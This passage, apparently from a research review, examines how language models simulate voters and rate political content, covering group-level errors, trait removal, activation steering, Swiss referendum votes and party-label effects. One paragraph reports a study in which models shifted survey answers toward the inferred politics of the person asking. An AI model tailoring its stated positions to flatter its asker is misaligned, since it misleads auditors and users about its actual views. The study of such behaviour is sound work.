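Llama's totals leaned Republican in 2012 and 2016, and Claude's leaned slightly Republican in 2012 and 2020. Democrats won in both 2012 and 2020. The totals therefore show neither a skew toward the winner nor a standing preference for Democrats.

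In *Political-LLM*, Llama 3.1 8B tended to avoid Republican answers for the 2016 election. The same model produced too many Republican votes when Qi and colleagues did not offer a "no preference" option and put the candidates in random order. This makes it more likely that the answer options or their order caused the lean away from Republican answers in *Political-LLM*, although the two prompts differed in other ways too.

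#### Race and small groups

Errors for racial groups were less consistent. In 2020, both models made Native American voters about 14 points too Democratic but were within a point for Black voters. Published exit polls include results for large racial groups, so some of the accuracy for Black voters may come from memorized figures.

The Native American result rests on only 89 people, so one vote changes the group's share by more than a percentage point. The largest error among several groups also tends to come from a small group, because small groups' shares vary more by chance. To allow for this, Qi and colleagues divided each racial group by gender and compared the largest error with the largest error after shuffling the gender labels. For Claude, the real divisions gave clearly larger errors in 2012 and 2016, but not in 2020.

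One error in the smaller groups recurred across elections and models. The simulated votes of Hispanic men, and of Hispanic voters with at most a high-school education, were often 15 to 22 points too Republican. Some of these groups had more than 200 people, so chance probably does not explain all of the errors.

#### Gaps that are too small or reversed

Models can also understate differences between groups. In South Korea's 2022 presidential election, exit polls showed a 24.9-point gap between men and women in their twenties in support for the conservative candidate. Kang's best-calibrated simulations produced gaps of only 6.0 to 6.8 points, but they got the broad pattern right, with a correlation of over 0.9 between simulated and exit-poll shares across age-sex groups.

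Simulations of policy opinions can get even the direction of a difference between social groups wrong. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) asked 640 simulated Koreans eight questions about the environment and low birth rates, then compared pairs of groups that differed in real surveys. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, the simulation matched the direction of the survey difference in 49 of 110 comparisons, reversed it in 51 and showed no difference in 10. It also did badly when the survey difference was more than 5 points, so small differences don't explain the errors. These are not votes, and the answers were often nearly unanimous, but the result shows that a recent model can still misjudge how groups differ.

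### Removing gender, education and race

To find out which traits cause the errors, Qi and colleagues gave the models one trait at a time. Given only a person's gender, Claude predicted in all 20 repetitions that every man would vote for one candidate and every woman for the other. This 100-point gender gap was about 18 times the real one. Llama declined to answer half of these prompts, mostly when the voter was a man.

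The full persona reduced the exaggeration but didn't eliminate it. The researchers then removed one trait at a time from the full 2020 personas. The table shows the largest and average errors, in points, among the groups defined by the missing trait, such as men and women for gender.

| Model | Trait removed | Largest error | Average error | Change in individual accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
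| Claude | Gender | 10.7 → 6.2 | 7.1 → 5.4 | −0.3 |
| Claude | Education | 10.9 → 3.9 | 4.8 → 2.1 | +0.2 |
| Claude | Race | 12.4 → 18.5 | 4.3 → 6.1 | −0.5 |
| Llama | Gender | 4.9 → 3.8 | 3.8 → 2.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama | Education | 6.3 → 7.2 | 3.5 → 3.4 | +1.2 |
| Llama | Race | 13.6 → 12.4 | 4.9 → 6.9 | 0.0 |

Removing gender cut Claude's largest gender-group error by 42 percent, and removing education cut its largest education-group error by 64 percent. Llama also improved without gender, but removing education did not clearly change its group errors.

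Removing race raised the average error by about 40 percent for both models. The Republican share that Claude predicted for Black voters went from within a point of the real figure to 18.5 points too high. Ideology is a poor substitute for race because many Black voters who call themselves moderate or conservative vote for Democrats. A model told only that such a voter is conservative will probably predict a Republican vote.

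Removing gender also made Claude's national total less accurate, which Qi and colleagues don't discuss. Without gender, Claude's errors for the two sexes were 6.2 and 4.6 points. The simulated gender gap was only 1.3 times the real one, so both errors must have been in the same direction. Claude's total was therefore off by about 5 points, compared with 3.1 when the personas included gender. This makes the run without gender better for studying the gender gap but worse for estimating the national total.

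### How accurate information can make groups less accurate

More information can't make a forecaster's probabilities worse, on average, if the forecaster uses it correctly, because the forecaster can ignore gender if it doesn't help. This doesn't hold for a simulation that always chooses the likelier vote, because it discards the probabilities.

Suppose an electorate has equal numbers of men and women, and 30 percent of each group are liberal, 40 percent moderate and 30 percent conservative. Five percent of liberals and 95 percent of conservatives vote Republican, as do 55 percent of moderate men and 45 percent of moderate women. A model given these figures that always predicts the more likely vote will predict that every moderate man votes Republican and every moderate woman votes Democratic.

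Now remove gender, and suppose the model falls back on age, making older moderates Republican and younger ones Democratic. If age says nothing about how moderates really vote and half of each sex are older, the results are:

| | Real vote | Simulation with gender | Simulation without gender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Republican share, men | 52% | 70% | 50% |
| Republican share, women | 48% | 30% | 50% |
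| Republican share, total | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Votes predicted correctly | | 79% | 77% |

Including gender makes the model's individual predictions slightly more accurate but turns a 4-point gap between men and women into a 40-point one, even though the model has learned nothing false about either group.

This can explain much of Claude's result, including the very small change in accuracy, but it can't explain Llama's gain in accuracy. If a model always chooses the vote that is actually more likely, more information can't lower its expected accuracy. Llama's accuracy rose by 1.2 points when education was removed, more than chance is likely to explain, so Llama must have been misusing that information. It may have given education too much weight, or counted it twice when ideology already accounted for most of its connection with the vote.

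Information can also fail to help because it describes people unlike those surveyed. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) builds personas from public records of people's behaviour to predict how demographic groups answer surveys. Personas built from data on unrelated subjects rarely did better than basic demographics, largely because the people in the data differed from those in the survey. Assigning the personas accurately to demographic groups improved the results substantially.

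A detailed written profile may add little to basic demographic traits. In the Korean simulation by Jang and colleagues, the average error was 41 points with no persona and 30 with four demographic traits. Adding a full written profile to those traits gave an error of 31 points.

### Repeated runs and fairness instructions

A simple way to reduce random errors is to ask the model about each persona several times and take the most common answer. If each answer had an independent 15 percent chance of being wrong, taking the majority of five would raise individual accuracy from 85 to about 97 percent.

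Claude's accuracy for 2020 rose from 84.7 to 84.8 percent. It gave the same vote in all five runs for more than 99 percent of respondents, so its errors were nearly the same in every run. Llama's answers varied more, with all five runs agreeing for 84 to 90 percent of respondents, but its group errors didn't improve reliably either.

Qi and colleagues also averaged the answers instead of taking a majority. If a persona votes Republican in three of five runs, a majority rule counts one Republican vote and averaging counts 0.6. They prove that the averaged result never has a larger group error than the worst single run. This guarantee helps little when every run has the same error. Averaging changed group errors by at most 1.5 points.

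Asking the model for a probability, as Neruda and colleagues did, might reduce the gender gap more, because a model that always answers "Trump" for a moderate man might put his chance of voting for Trump at only 60 percent.

#### An instruction that increased the error

The next remedy was an instruction to consider individual factors such as ideology, and to avoid under-representing the voting preferences of the person's racial or ethnic community. For Claude in 2020, this roughly doubled the error for Native American voters, from 12.4 to 25.8 points too Democratic. The group is so small that the increase amounts to about 12 votes, but the error also grew elsewhere. In 2012, it rose from 4.0 to 14.0 points too Democratic for Asian and Pacific Islander voters.

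The wording probably encouraged this by implying that each racial community has a shared voting preference and instructing the model to give that preference more weight. If the model already exaggerates the preference, the instruction makes the exaggeration worse.

Fairness in a simulation differs from fairness in decisions such as hiring. An employer may want to treat two groups alike, but a simulated electorate should reproduce real differences in how they vote, so making their vote shares more equal than they really are would be an error.

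Qi and colleagues then put the individual factors and the community's voting pattern in separate parts of the prompt, and told the model not to let the community's pattern override the individual factors. This reduced the error in Llama's totals from 8.3 to 1.9 points in 2012 and from 4.7 to 0.4 in 2016. But the share of individual votes predicted correctly in 2012 fell from 78.6 to 75.7 percent. The prompt mostly moved all groups toward the Democrats, which offset Llama's Republican lean without correcting the differences between groups.

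Both instructions addressed race, but the most consistent errors involved gender and education. The men Claude simulated remained 8 to 11 points too Republican with either prompt. An instruction that warned against exaggerating the gender gap might work better, although the model would need a rough estimate of the real gap to correct by the right amount.

### Steering a model's activations

Researchers can also change the calculations inside an open model. As Llama 3.1 8B processes a prompt, each of its 32 layers produces a list of 4,096 numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. Steering means adding a multiple of another list of the same length, called a direction, to the activations. This can change what the model writes.

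Qi and colleagues compared Llama's activations for 100 white respondents with those for 100 Black, Hispanic or Asian respondents. They found the main direction that separated the two sets and added it to the activations at layer 16 for personas of every race.

This steering changed 367 of the 5,141 simulated votes for 2020, 315 of them toward the Democrats and 52 toward the Republicans. Every racial, gender and education group became more Democratic overall. The error in the total grew from 1.4 to 6.6 points, and the largest error for a gender group rose from 5.2 to 10.1 points. Steering at four times the strength was much worse, making 99 percent of votes Democratic in a test on 200 respondents.

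This is probably because the direction represented being non-white, which the model associates with voting Democratic. Adding it to a white persona's activations made them more like those of Black, Hispanic and Asian personas. The procedure gave the model no information about which votes it had predicted incorrectly.

#### How researchers find a partisan direction

A direction in a model's activations can also separate the two parties. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, asked three open models to write statements as each of 552 American politicians. They used the models' activations to predict each politician's position on a liberal–conservative scale based on votes in Congress. Linear predictions worked well, mostly with activations from the middle layers.

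Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used the same Llama model as Qi and colleagues and 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. For each layer, Tam fitted a probe, a small statistical model that predicts the author's party from the activations. If h is the list of activations and w is a list of weights, the probe calculates

s = h · w = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + h₄₀₉₆w₄₀₉₆.

Logistic regression chooses the weights so that Republican tweets tend to get higher scores than Democratic ones. The weights are then the partisan direction.

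At layer 18 the probe had an AUC of 0.945, meaning that it scored the Republican tweet higher in 94.5 percent of random pairs of one Republican and one Democratic tweet. Its AUC was 0.935 on tweets left out of the fitting. When Tam asked the model for the author's party, it was right for 64.4 percent of tweets. AUC and accuracy measure different things, but these results suggest that the activations contain more information about party than the model's answers do.

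The method used to find the direction also matters. The average difference between Republican and Democratic activations gave an AUC of only 0.715. Qi and colleagues' racial direction was very close to an average difference, so a fitted probe might have separated the groups better, though its direction would still have been for race rather than for errors in simulated votes.

#### Why one direction cannot correct different errors

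In its simplest form, steering replaces h with h + αw, where α sets the strength. If w has length 1, the new score is

s′ = (h + αw) · w = s + α.

Every persona's score therefore moves by the same amount. Suppose a model gives a Republican vote to any persona with a score above zero. A moderate man scores +0.3 but voted Democratic, and a moderate woman scores −0.3 but voted Republican. No value of α can correct both votes, because his requires lowering all the scores by at least 0.3 and hers requires raising them by more than 0.3.

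The same applies to groups. In 2020, Claude's Republican share was 10.6 points too high for men and 3.5 points too low for women. Moving both groups 3.1 points toward the Democrats would correct the total, but men would still be 7.5 points too Republican and women would be 6.6 points too Democratic. The gender gap would be exactly as exaggerated as before. (In a real model, later layers transform the activations further, so the votes don't all move by the same amount.)

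Steering can also change what a model writes in unexpected ways. When Tam had Llama complete "Medicare for All would", pushing the activations left produced praise for fair access to healthcare, and pushing them right produced a warning to taxpayers that included an apparently invented quotation from a Republican congressman. But for "Repealing Obamacare would", both directions produced arguments against repeal.

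One reason may be that a partisan direction includes more than politics. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) found that Llama's ordinary answers scored slightly Republican even though the text was balanced. Most of that score was a constant inherited from the tweets used in the analysis. The largest remaining contribution came from a formal style with numbered points and citations, which was more common in Republican tweets. Adjusting the model until its score was zero might therefore change its style without making its politics more neutral.

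Unlike Tam, Zhang (2025) simulated voters, testing Kim and colleagues' method on votes as well as text in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*. Steering strongly affected which political statements the models judged biased, but had only a limited effect on whether a liberal or conservative persona would choose Biden or Trump. The prompts stated the persona's ideology, which may have determined most of the votes regardless of steering.

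#### Vectors matched to each persona

An obvious improvement is to use different directions for different people. In *Parametric Social Identity Injection and Diversification in Public Opinion Simulation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made a separate direction for each value of a trait, such as a level of education or a marital status. They averaged the model's activations when it answered as someone with that value, then subtracted the average across all values of the trait. They then gave each persona only the directions that matched its traits, plus some random variation so that similar personas would not all answer alike.

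Matching directions to traits brought simulated answers closer to real ones in all four models tested on questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. For Llama 3.1 8B, the KL divergence between the distributions of simulated and real answers, which is zero when they are identical, was 0.40, compared with 0.81 for ordinary persona prompts. The study did not simulate votes or measure errors by social group. The method could widen a gender gap that the model already exaggerates, because the directions come from how the model represents men and women.

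Another option is to read the activations without changing them. In *Reading Between the Tokens*, Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) trained probes on parties' policy positions and used them to find the parts of a model that promote each party's name. They measured how strongly each persona activated these parts and combined the measurements into vote shares for groups. Unlike uniform steering, this method treats each persona separately, and it can detect a slight preference that disappears when the model has to choose one party.

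Across seven models and six national elections, including the 2024 US election, these shares were often closer to survey results than the models' output probabilities were. For many countries, the internal readings were more useful for traits such as age, education and employment, while results for opinions varied more between countries. The gains also depended on the party and the model. The method requires access to a model's internal calculations, so outside researchers can't use it on closed models such as Claude.

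## Policy information and party labels in other political judgements

Researchers also use language models for political tasks that don't involve simulating surveyed voters. Models vote on real proposals without a persona, predict how legislators will vote, and rate the slant of policy statements and news. In several experiments, researchers added policy information or a party name to these tasks and measured how the models' answers changed.

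### Official booklets for Swiss referendums

Before each federal referendum, Swiss voters receive an official booklet about the proposals. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Joel Barmettler gave nine leading models the booklets for 48 referendums between March 2021 and March 2026 and asked them to vote yes or no. The models had no persona and saw each proposal at three levels of detail: a short summary, the summary with factual background, and the full text with arguments from both sides. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote on 98 percent of the German summaries, so the main results cover eight models.

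Barmettler also gave 66 models the questionnaire from Smartvote, a Swiss website that helps voters compare candidates. The questions cover policies such as a national minimum wage. Barmettler compared the models' answers with those of 184 members of parliament, and the models' referendum votes with the parties' official recommendations.

On the questionnaire, the models agreed most with the parties of the left, and agreement fell toward the right. On the referendums, most of them agreed most with the centrist Die Mitte or the centre-right FDP. The eight models were on average 4 points closer to the Social Democrats than to Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but 22 points closer to Die Mitte on the referendums. (The sizes are only roughly comparable, because the questionnaire had four answer options and the referendums had two.)

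The questionnaire prompts included arguments for and against each policy, while the main referendum results come from short summaries without arguments. The models looked more centrist when the prompts included less of the debate, so more information can't explain this shift.

Adding detail to the referendum prompts changed few votes. Depending on the model, 81 to 96 percent of the votes were the same at all three levels of detail. Grok was the main exception. It approved 6 percent of the proposals from the summaries and 25 percent from the full text, but it answered only 36 of the 48 full-text prompts. Even if all 12 missing votes had been "no", its approval rate would still have risen to 19 percent.

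The amount of detail had a larger effect on whether some models answered at all. Gemini's refusal rate fell from 98 to 13 percent with the full text, while Grok refused more often. Language mattered more than detail for some models. Mistral gave the same answer in all four national languages on only half of the proposals, and Llama did so on 58 percent.

Barmettler suggests that models may agree with progressive principles but become cautious when a concrete law involves trade-offs. Grok and Mistral fit this explanation well, since they rejected 94 and 83 percent of the proposals, respectively, and treated progressive and conservative ones alike.

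Parliamentary votes are a problem for this explanation. Chen, Elderson Nosti and colleagues asked models to vote on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish parliamentary motions. These are also concrete proposals, but the models agreed most with left-wing parties in all three countries. Most of the models were older and much smaller than those in the Swiss study, so the two results may not conflict. Still, the parliamentary results make it unlikely that a concrete proposal is enough to make every model centrist.

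#### Whether GPT-5.4 remembered the results

GPT-5.4's votes matched the popular result in 47 of the 48 referendums, or 97.9 percent. Many of these results could have been in its training text, and the prompts made recall easier by including each referendum's title and date.

The close votes make it more likely that GPT-5.4 remembered the results. In 13 referendums the winning side had no more than 55 percent, and GPT-5.4 matched the outcome in 12 of them. Random guessing would do that well about once in 600 attempts. A model that judged proposals on their merits would have no obvious reason to side so reliably with a narrow majority of Swiss voters. Another model also matched 12, but the other six matched only 5 to 9.

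Barmettler's main check compares referendums held before and after a model's release. Command A matched 80 percent of the earlier results and 75 percent of the later ones, and Llama 4 Maverick matched 75 and 62.5 percent. Each had only eight later referendums, so one referendum changes the later score by 12.5 percentage points. Neither model had an unusually high score that needed explaining, and Barmettler gives no before-and-after figures for GPT-5.4. A release date is also a rough substitute for a training cutoff, because referendums held between the two dates count as "before release" although the model couldn't have learned their results.

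Barmettler also points out that a model answering from memory should give the same answers in every language, which Mistral and Llama did not do. But GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9 percent of the proposals, which is at least compatible with memory.

Memory of the results might also account for part of the shift to the centre. Barmettler argues that it can't, because knowing a result doesn't determine which party's recommendation a vote will match, but a model that simply repeats the results will agree with each party exactly as often as that party is on the winning side. Centrist parties tend to win more often because they can form a majority with either wing. GPT-5.4 differed from the public only once, so its agreement with each party is almost fixed by the party's record of wins and losses. Memory doesn't explain the shift in models that matched the public much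 less often.

A better test would use referendums held after GPT-5.4's training cutoff, or realistic proposals that never went to a vote. Researchers could also ask the model for each referendum's result and check whether its simulated votes match the public's less often when it can't give the correct result.

### Slanted campaign information in Georgia

In their 2024 election simulation, Zhou and colleagues directly tested how the wording of policy information affects simulated votes. They had six models vote as Georgia residents in four contexts: no campaign information, a neutral summary of both candidates' policies, a version that raised doubts about Harris, and a version that kept those doubts and added praise for Trump. The table gives Trump's share of the two-party vote in percent, calculated from their results. His real share was about 51 percent.

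| Model | No context | Neutral | Doubts about Harris | Doubts and praise for Trump |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-Max (April 2024) | 48.5 | 55.6 | 66.5 | 63.9 |
| Qwen-Max (September 2024) | 40.5 | 40.7 | 44.3 | 45.3 |
| GPT-4o | 52.6 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 50.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.2 | 49.0 | 56.7 | 52.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42.0 | 47.1 | 56.0 | 47.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 55.4 | 50.9 | 54.8 | 56.9 |

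The neutral summary reduced the average error only from about 5.5 to 4.6 points. It improved the totals of four models, one of them barely, and worsened those of the April Qwen-Max and GPT-4o, moving these two about 7 points in opposite directions. The range across models stayed at about 15 points. Party agendas and biographies had also increased GPT-4o's error with the ANES personas, so policy information does not reliably reduce skew.

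Both slanted versions raised Trump's share in all six models compared with the neutral version. But in three of the models, his share was lower when the text both praised him and cast doubt on Harris than when it only cast doubt on Harris. In Gemini, the difference was more than 8 points. The version with praise also changed other sentences. For example, it replaced a remark that Trump's position on abortion might appeal to conservatives with a claim that it had broad appeal. The personas did not include ideology, so a model may have relied on the original remark to decide who would vote for him.

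Besides policy information, the neutral text contains several remarks about which voters might like each candidate. These remarks in effect give the model part of a theory of how people vote.

Zhou and colleagues chose the April version of Qwen-Max as their main model and describe it as more neutral than the September version. Its initial result was close to the real one, but its results also varied the most, with a range of 18 points across the four contexts. The September version was less accurate, but its results varied much less. A model's error in one context and its sensitivity to slanted text are evidently different properties.

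Even neutral wording can have a large effect. In a Pennsylvania test with the April model, Harris's support ranged from 36.2 to 58.6 percent across eight versions of the context. Zhou and colleagues call these minor rephrasings, but one version removed the remarks about which voters might like each candidate. The order of the candidates in the answer format also mattered. One simulated voter, a woman over 75, had a 0.5 probability of voting for Harris and 0.3 for Trump when Trump was listed first, and the reverse when Harris was listed first.

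### Political groups in the European Parliament

A party label gives a model more specific evidence than a policy summary because it describes the person whose vote the model has to predict. In *Demographics and Democracy*, Yang, Han and Baldwin tested this with members of the European Parliament. They linked about 22,000 debate speeches to recorded votes and asked five models whether each speaker had voted for or against the proposal. Their test set contained equal numbers of votes for and against. One version of the prompt included the debate topic and the speech, and the other also named the speaker's political group.

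These are the percentages of votes that three of the models predicted correctly, without and then with the group's name:

| Group | Position | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Left | Far left | 75.2 → 77.4 | 68.4 → 68.4 | 47.4 → 49.0 |
| Greens | Left | 66.2 → 67.6 | 64.8 → 71.7 | 61.4 → 63.5 |
| Socialists and Democrats | Centre-left | 88.1 → 87.7 | 76.2 → 75.3 | 88.9 → 87.7 |
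| Renew Europe | Centre | 88.5 → 89.9 | 80.6 → 85.6 | 86.3 → 85.6 |
| European People's Party | Centre-right | 83.0 → 82.7 | 79.6 → 83.0 | 81.3 → 81.0 |
| Conservatives and Reformists | Right | 83.8 → 86.9 | 76.1 → 86.9 | 53.6 → 50.5 |
| Identity and Democracy | Far right | 86.1 → 88.6 | 80.4 → 85.0 | 60.0 → 63.2 |

Averaged over all five models, accuracy rose by 3.1 points for the far-right group and 1.1 points for the far-left group, and didn't change for the centre-left. Yang and colleagues conclude that the label particularly helps with groups at the extremes. The evidence is reasonable for the far right but weak for the far left, where 1.1 points amounts to one or two speeches.

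The label also did little to even out accuracy across the groups. GPT-4o's accuracy differed by 22.3 points between its best and worst groups, both with and without the label. The gap narrowed for Claude 3.5 but widened for Gemini.

The gains are probably small because a speech already contains much of the relevant evidence. GPT-4o predicted about 84 percent of votes correctly with the speech, but only about 50 percent from the topic and the speaker's gender. Similarly, removing ideology from an American persona has little effect if party identification remains. Yang and colleagues didn't test the group's name without the speech, so their results don't show how much the label helps by itself. It could help a lot, since members of a group vote together about 95 percent of the time. Predicting each vote from how the rest of the speaker's group voted is correct 88 percent of the time.

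An improvement after adding a label doesn't prove that the model used the information in it. Yang and colleagues also added the speaker's gender to the prompt, which raised Claude's accuracy from 80.6 to 82.0 percent. When they reversed every speaker's gender, accuracy was 82.1 percent, so the improvement must have come from something other than the gender information, such as a small change in the prompt. They did not try this with political groups. Lower accuracy after naming the wrong group would be much better evidence that naming the right one was useful.

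Personas without a speech may be less effective. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) used Llama 3 70B and Qwen 72B to predict members' votes from personas, some of them based on Wikipedia. With every method, the models did best on the centre-left and liberal groups and worst on the far left, the right and the far right. Personas changed the predicted votes, but not enough to make them accurate for groups whose politics differed from the models' political leaning.

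### Party names on policy statements

A model should use the speaker's party when predicting a vote. If a member of a group that nearly always opposes climate laws gives a mild speech about one, the best prediction is a vote against it, even though the speech alone might suggest a vote in favour. If the task is instead to rate how favourable the speech is, the group's record is irrelevant, and a model that rates the speech as hostile because of that record has made a mistake.

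Let T be a text, L a party label and V a vote. A vote prediction estimates P(V | T, L), which should depend on L whenever the party provides evidence about the vote that the text does not. A judgement of content estimates a score f(T), which depends only on the text. Two copies of the same text with different labels must therefore get the same score, and any difference is an error.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, ran an early test of this kind. They repeated a 2018 experiment in which ten people rated 200 statements on immigration from Austrian party manifestos as positive, negative, or neutral/unclear. Each statement named one of four parties, chosen at random, or no party. For example, the labelled versions of "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" inserted a party's name after "We".

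Vallejo Vera and Driggers gave all five versions of every statement to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. They ran each model ten times and used its most common answer. These are the estimated effects on the log odds of a more positive rating, with standard errors in brackets. Zero means no effect.

| Party named | Position | Human raters | Language models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
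| Greens | Left | 1.18 (0.21) | 2.37 (0.18) |
| Social Democrats | Centre-left | 0.00 (0.21) | 1.10 (0.16) |
| People's Party | Centre-right | −0.09 (0.21) | −0.40 (0.15) |
| Freedom Party | Far right | −0.92 (0.21) | −2.93 (0.17) |

People reacted only to the Greens and the Freedom Party, while the models reacted to all four parties. The difference between models and people is clear for the Social Democrats, but for the People's Party it is small enough to be due to chance.

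How much more biased the models were than people depends on which statements are considered. For a statement of typical positivity, the Greens' name raised the models' estimated chance of a positive rating by about 46 points, from 14 to 60 percent, compared with a rise of 22 points among people. Averaged over all the statements, the models' increase was only 13.9 points, because many statements were clear enough that no label would change the rating. The Freedom Party's name lowered the models' average chance by 15.9 points.

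These errors could distort research on political parties. Suppose the Greens and the Freedom Party published identical statements. With the party names left in, the share of statements the models rated as positive would be about 30 percentage points higher for the Greens. A researcher might report this gap as a difference between the manifestos, even though it came entirely from the models' associations with the names. Removing the names before the rating is easy and would prevent this.

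#### Votes on motions from a named party

Chen, Elderson Nosti and colleagues found a similar effect when models voted on motions. They attributed the same motion text to each party in the country's parliament and compared the votes with those on an unattributed version. GPT-4o mini became less willing to support motions attributed to right-wing parties in all three countries. Llama 2 7B often became more supportive regardless of the party named. The negative effects were stronger and followed ideology more closely than the positive ones.

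A real legislator might have good reasons to care who proposed a motion, such as a coalition agreement. The models were not playing legislators with such commitments, and the motion would have the same effect whoever proposed it. If the aim is to measure a model's position on policy, it is an error for the model's answer to change with the proposer. This change also resembles the effect of replacing Trump in an election forecast, where a name changed the model's answer in ways that the party alone did not.

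A label can affect a model's answers even when it describes the person asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested models on survey questions under six conditions, including some that presented the asker as a researcher at the left-leaning Center for American Progress or the conservative Heritage Foundation. The models' answers moved toward the asker's apparent politics, which shouldn't matter if the question is about the model's own position. A Republican identity moved the answers much further than a Democratic one, partly because they were already close to Democrats' answers and had little room to move in that direction.

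### The outlet behind a headline

Ideology ratings of news show how a label can improve measured accuracy while making a judgement worse. Haroon, Wojcieszak and Chhabra (2025), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, asked three models to classify news articles and YouTube videos as liberal, neutral or conservative. They used one set of videos and two sets of articles, from Ad Fontes and AllSides, organisations that rate political bias in the news. These are GPT-4o's accuracies without worked examples, in percent:

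| Information given | YouTube | Ad Fontes | AllSides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Title only | 64 | 69 | 50 |
| Source only | 63 | 80 | 88 |
| Title and source | 64 | 78 | 74 |

On both sets of articles, GPT-4o was more accurate when given only the outlet's name than when given only the headline. For AllSides, adding the headline to the outlet's name lowered accuracy by 14 points. Nearly every AllSides article had the same rating as its outlet, so a model could score well without using the article. With the source and 12 worked examples, GPT-4o reached 74 percent accuracy on YouTube and 87 percent on both sets of articles.

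Naming the source changed GPT-4o's ratings of some titles, even though their wording stayed the same. The model rated the headline "Haberman says Trump has been diminished but isn't dead politically" as neutral, but as liberal when the prompt named CNN. Its rating of the title of a video about the yule log tradition changed from neutral to conservative when the prompt named Fox News.

Haroon and colleagues separately examined items whose slant differed from their outlet's. For 21 liberal or neutral videos from conservative sources, GPT-4o was right about 45 percent of the time from the title alone. With the source added, it got all of them wrong. The sample is small, but the change is too large to dismiss, and these are the items for which a researcher would need the model to judge content.

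For 38 neutral or conservative Ad Fontes articles from sources listed as liberal, accuracy rose from 58 to 70 percent when GPT-4o was given both the title and the source. The sources listed as liberal included the Associated Press and CBS News. GPT-4o may classify such outlets as neutral. If so, their names would help it recognise neutral articles.

The YouTube benchmark's labels came from the politics of the Twitter users who shared each video, not from the video's content. If mostly conservatives share a Fox News video about a yule log, the benchmark can label it conservative, and a model that gives the same answer based on the channel's name is marked correct. The name is good evidence of who will share a video, but a conservative channel can post videos with no conservative content. Researchers who want to measure content need a benchmark whose raters didn't know the source.

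### Choosing a test for the task

Predictions and judgements of content need different tests. To test a prediction, a researcher can add the true label and check whether more answers are correct, then add false labels and check whether accuracy falls. When a model judges content, its answers should stay the same whichever label is attached. A vote simulation is a prediction, so changing a persona from liberal to conservative should change many of its votes. The amount of change also matters, because models can rely too heavily on a relevant label, as GPT-4o did with ideology.

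Some tasks fall between the two. The phrase "a modern and objective immigration policy" is vague, so a reader who wants to know what the party would do in government has good reason to ask which party wrote it. Vallejo Vera and Driggers make the similar point that a party name can improve a rating if the model's associations with the party are correct. The researcher has to decide whether the rating should describe the sentence or the party's intentions.

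The Austrian experiment could also test how well models simulate people. A model meant to reproduce the ten human raters should react to the party names as they did, by rating the Greens more positively, rating the Freedom Party more negatively and leaving its ratings of the Social Democrats unchanged. Ignoring the labels would then be a mistake. The models' reaction to the Social Democrats would be wrong whether or not the aim was to reproduce the raters, because the human raters didn't have that bias.
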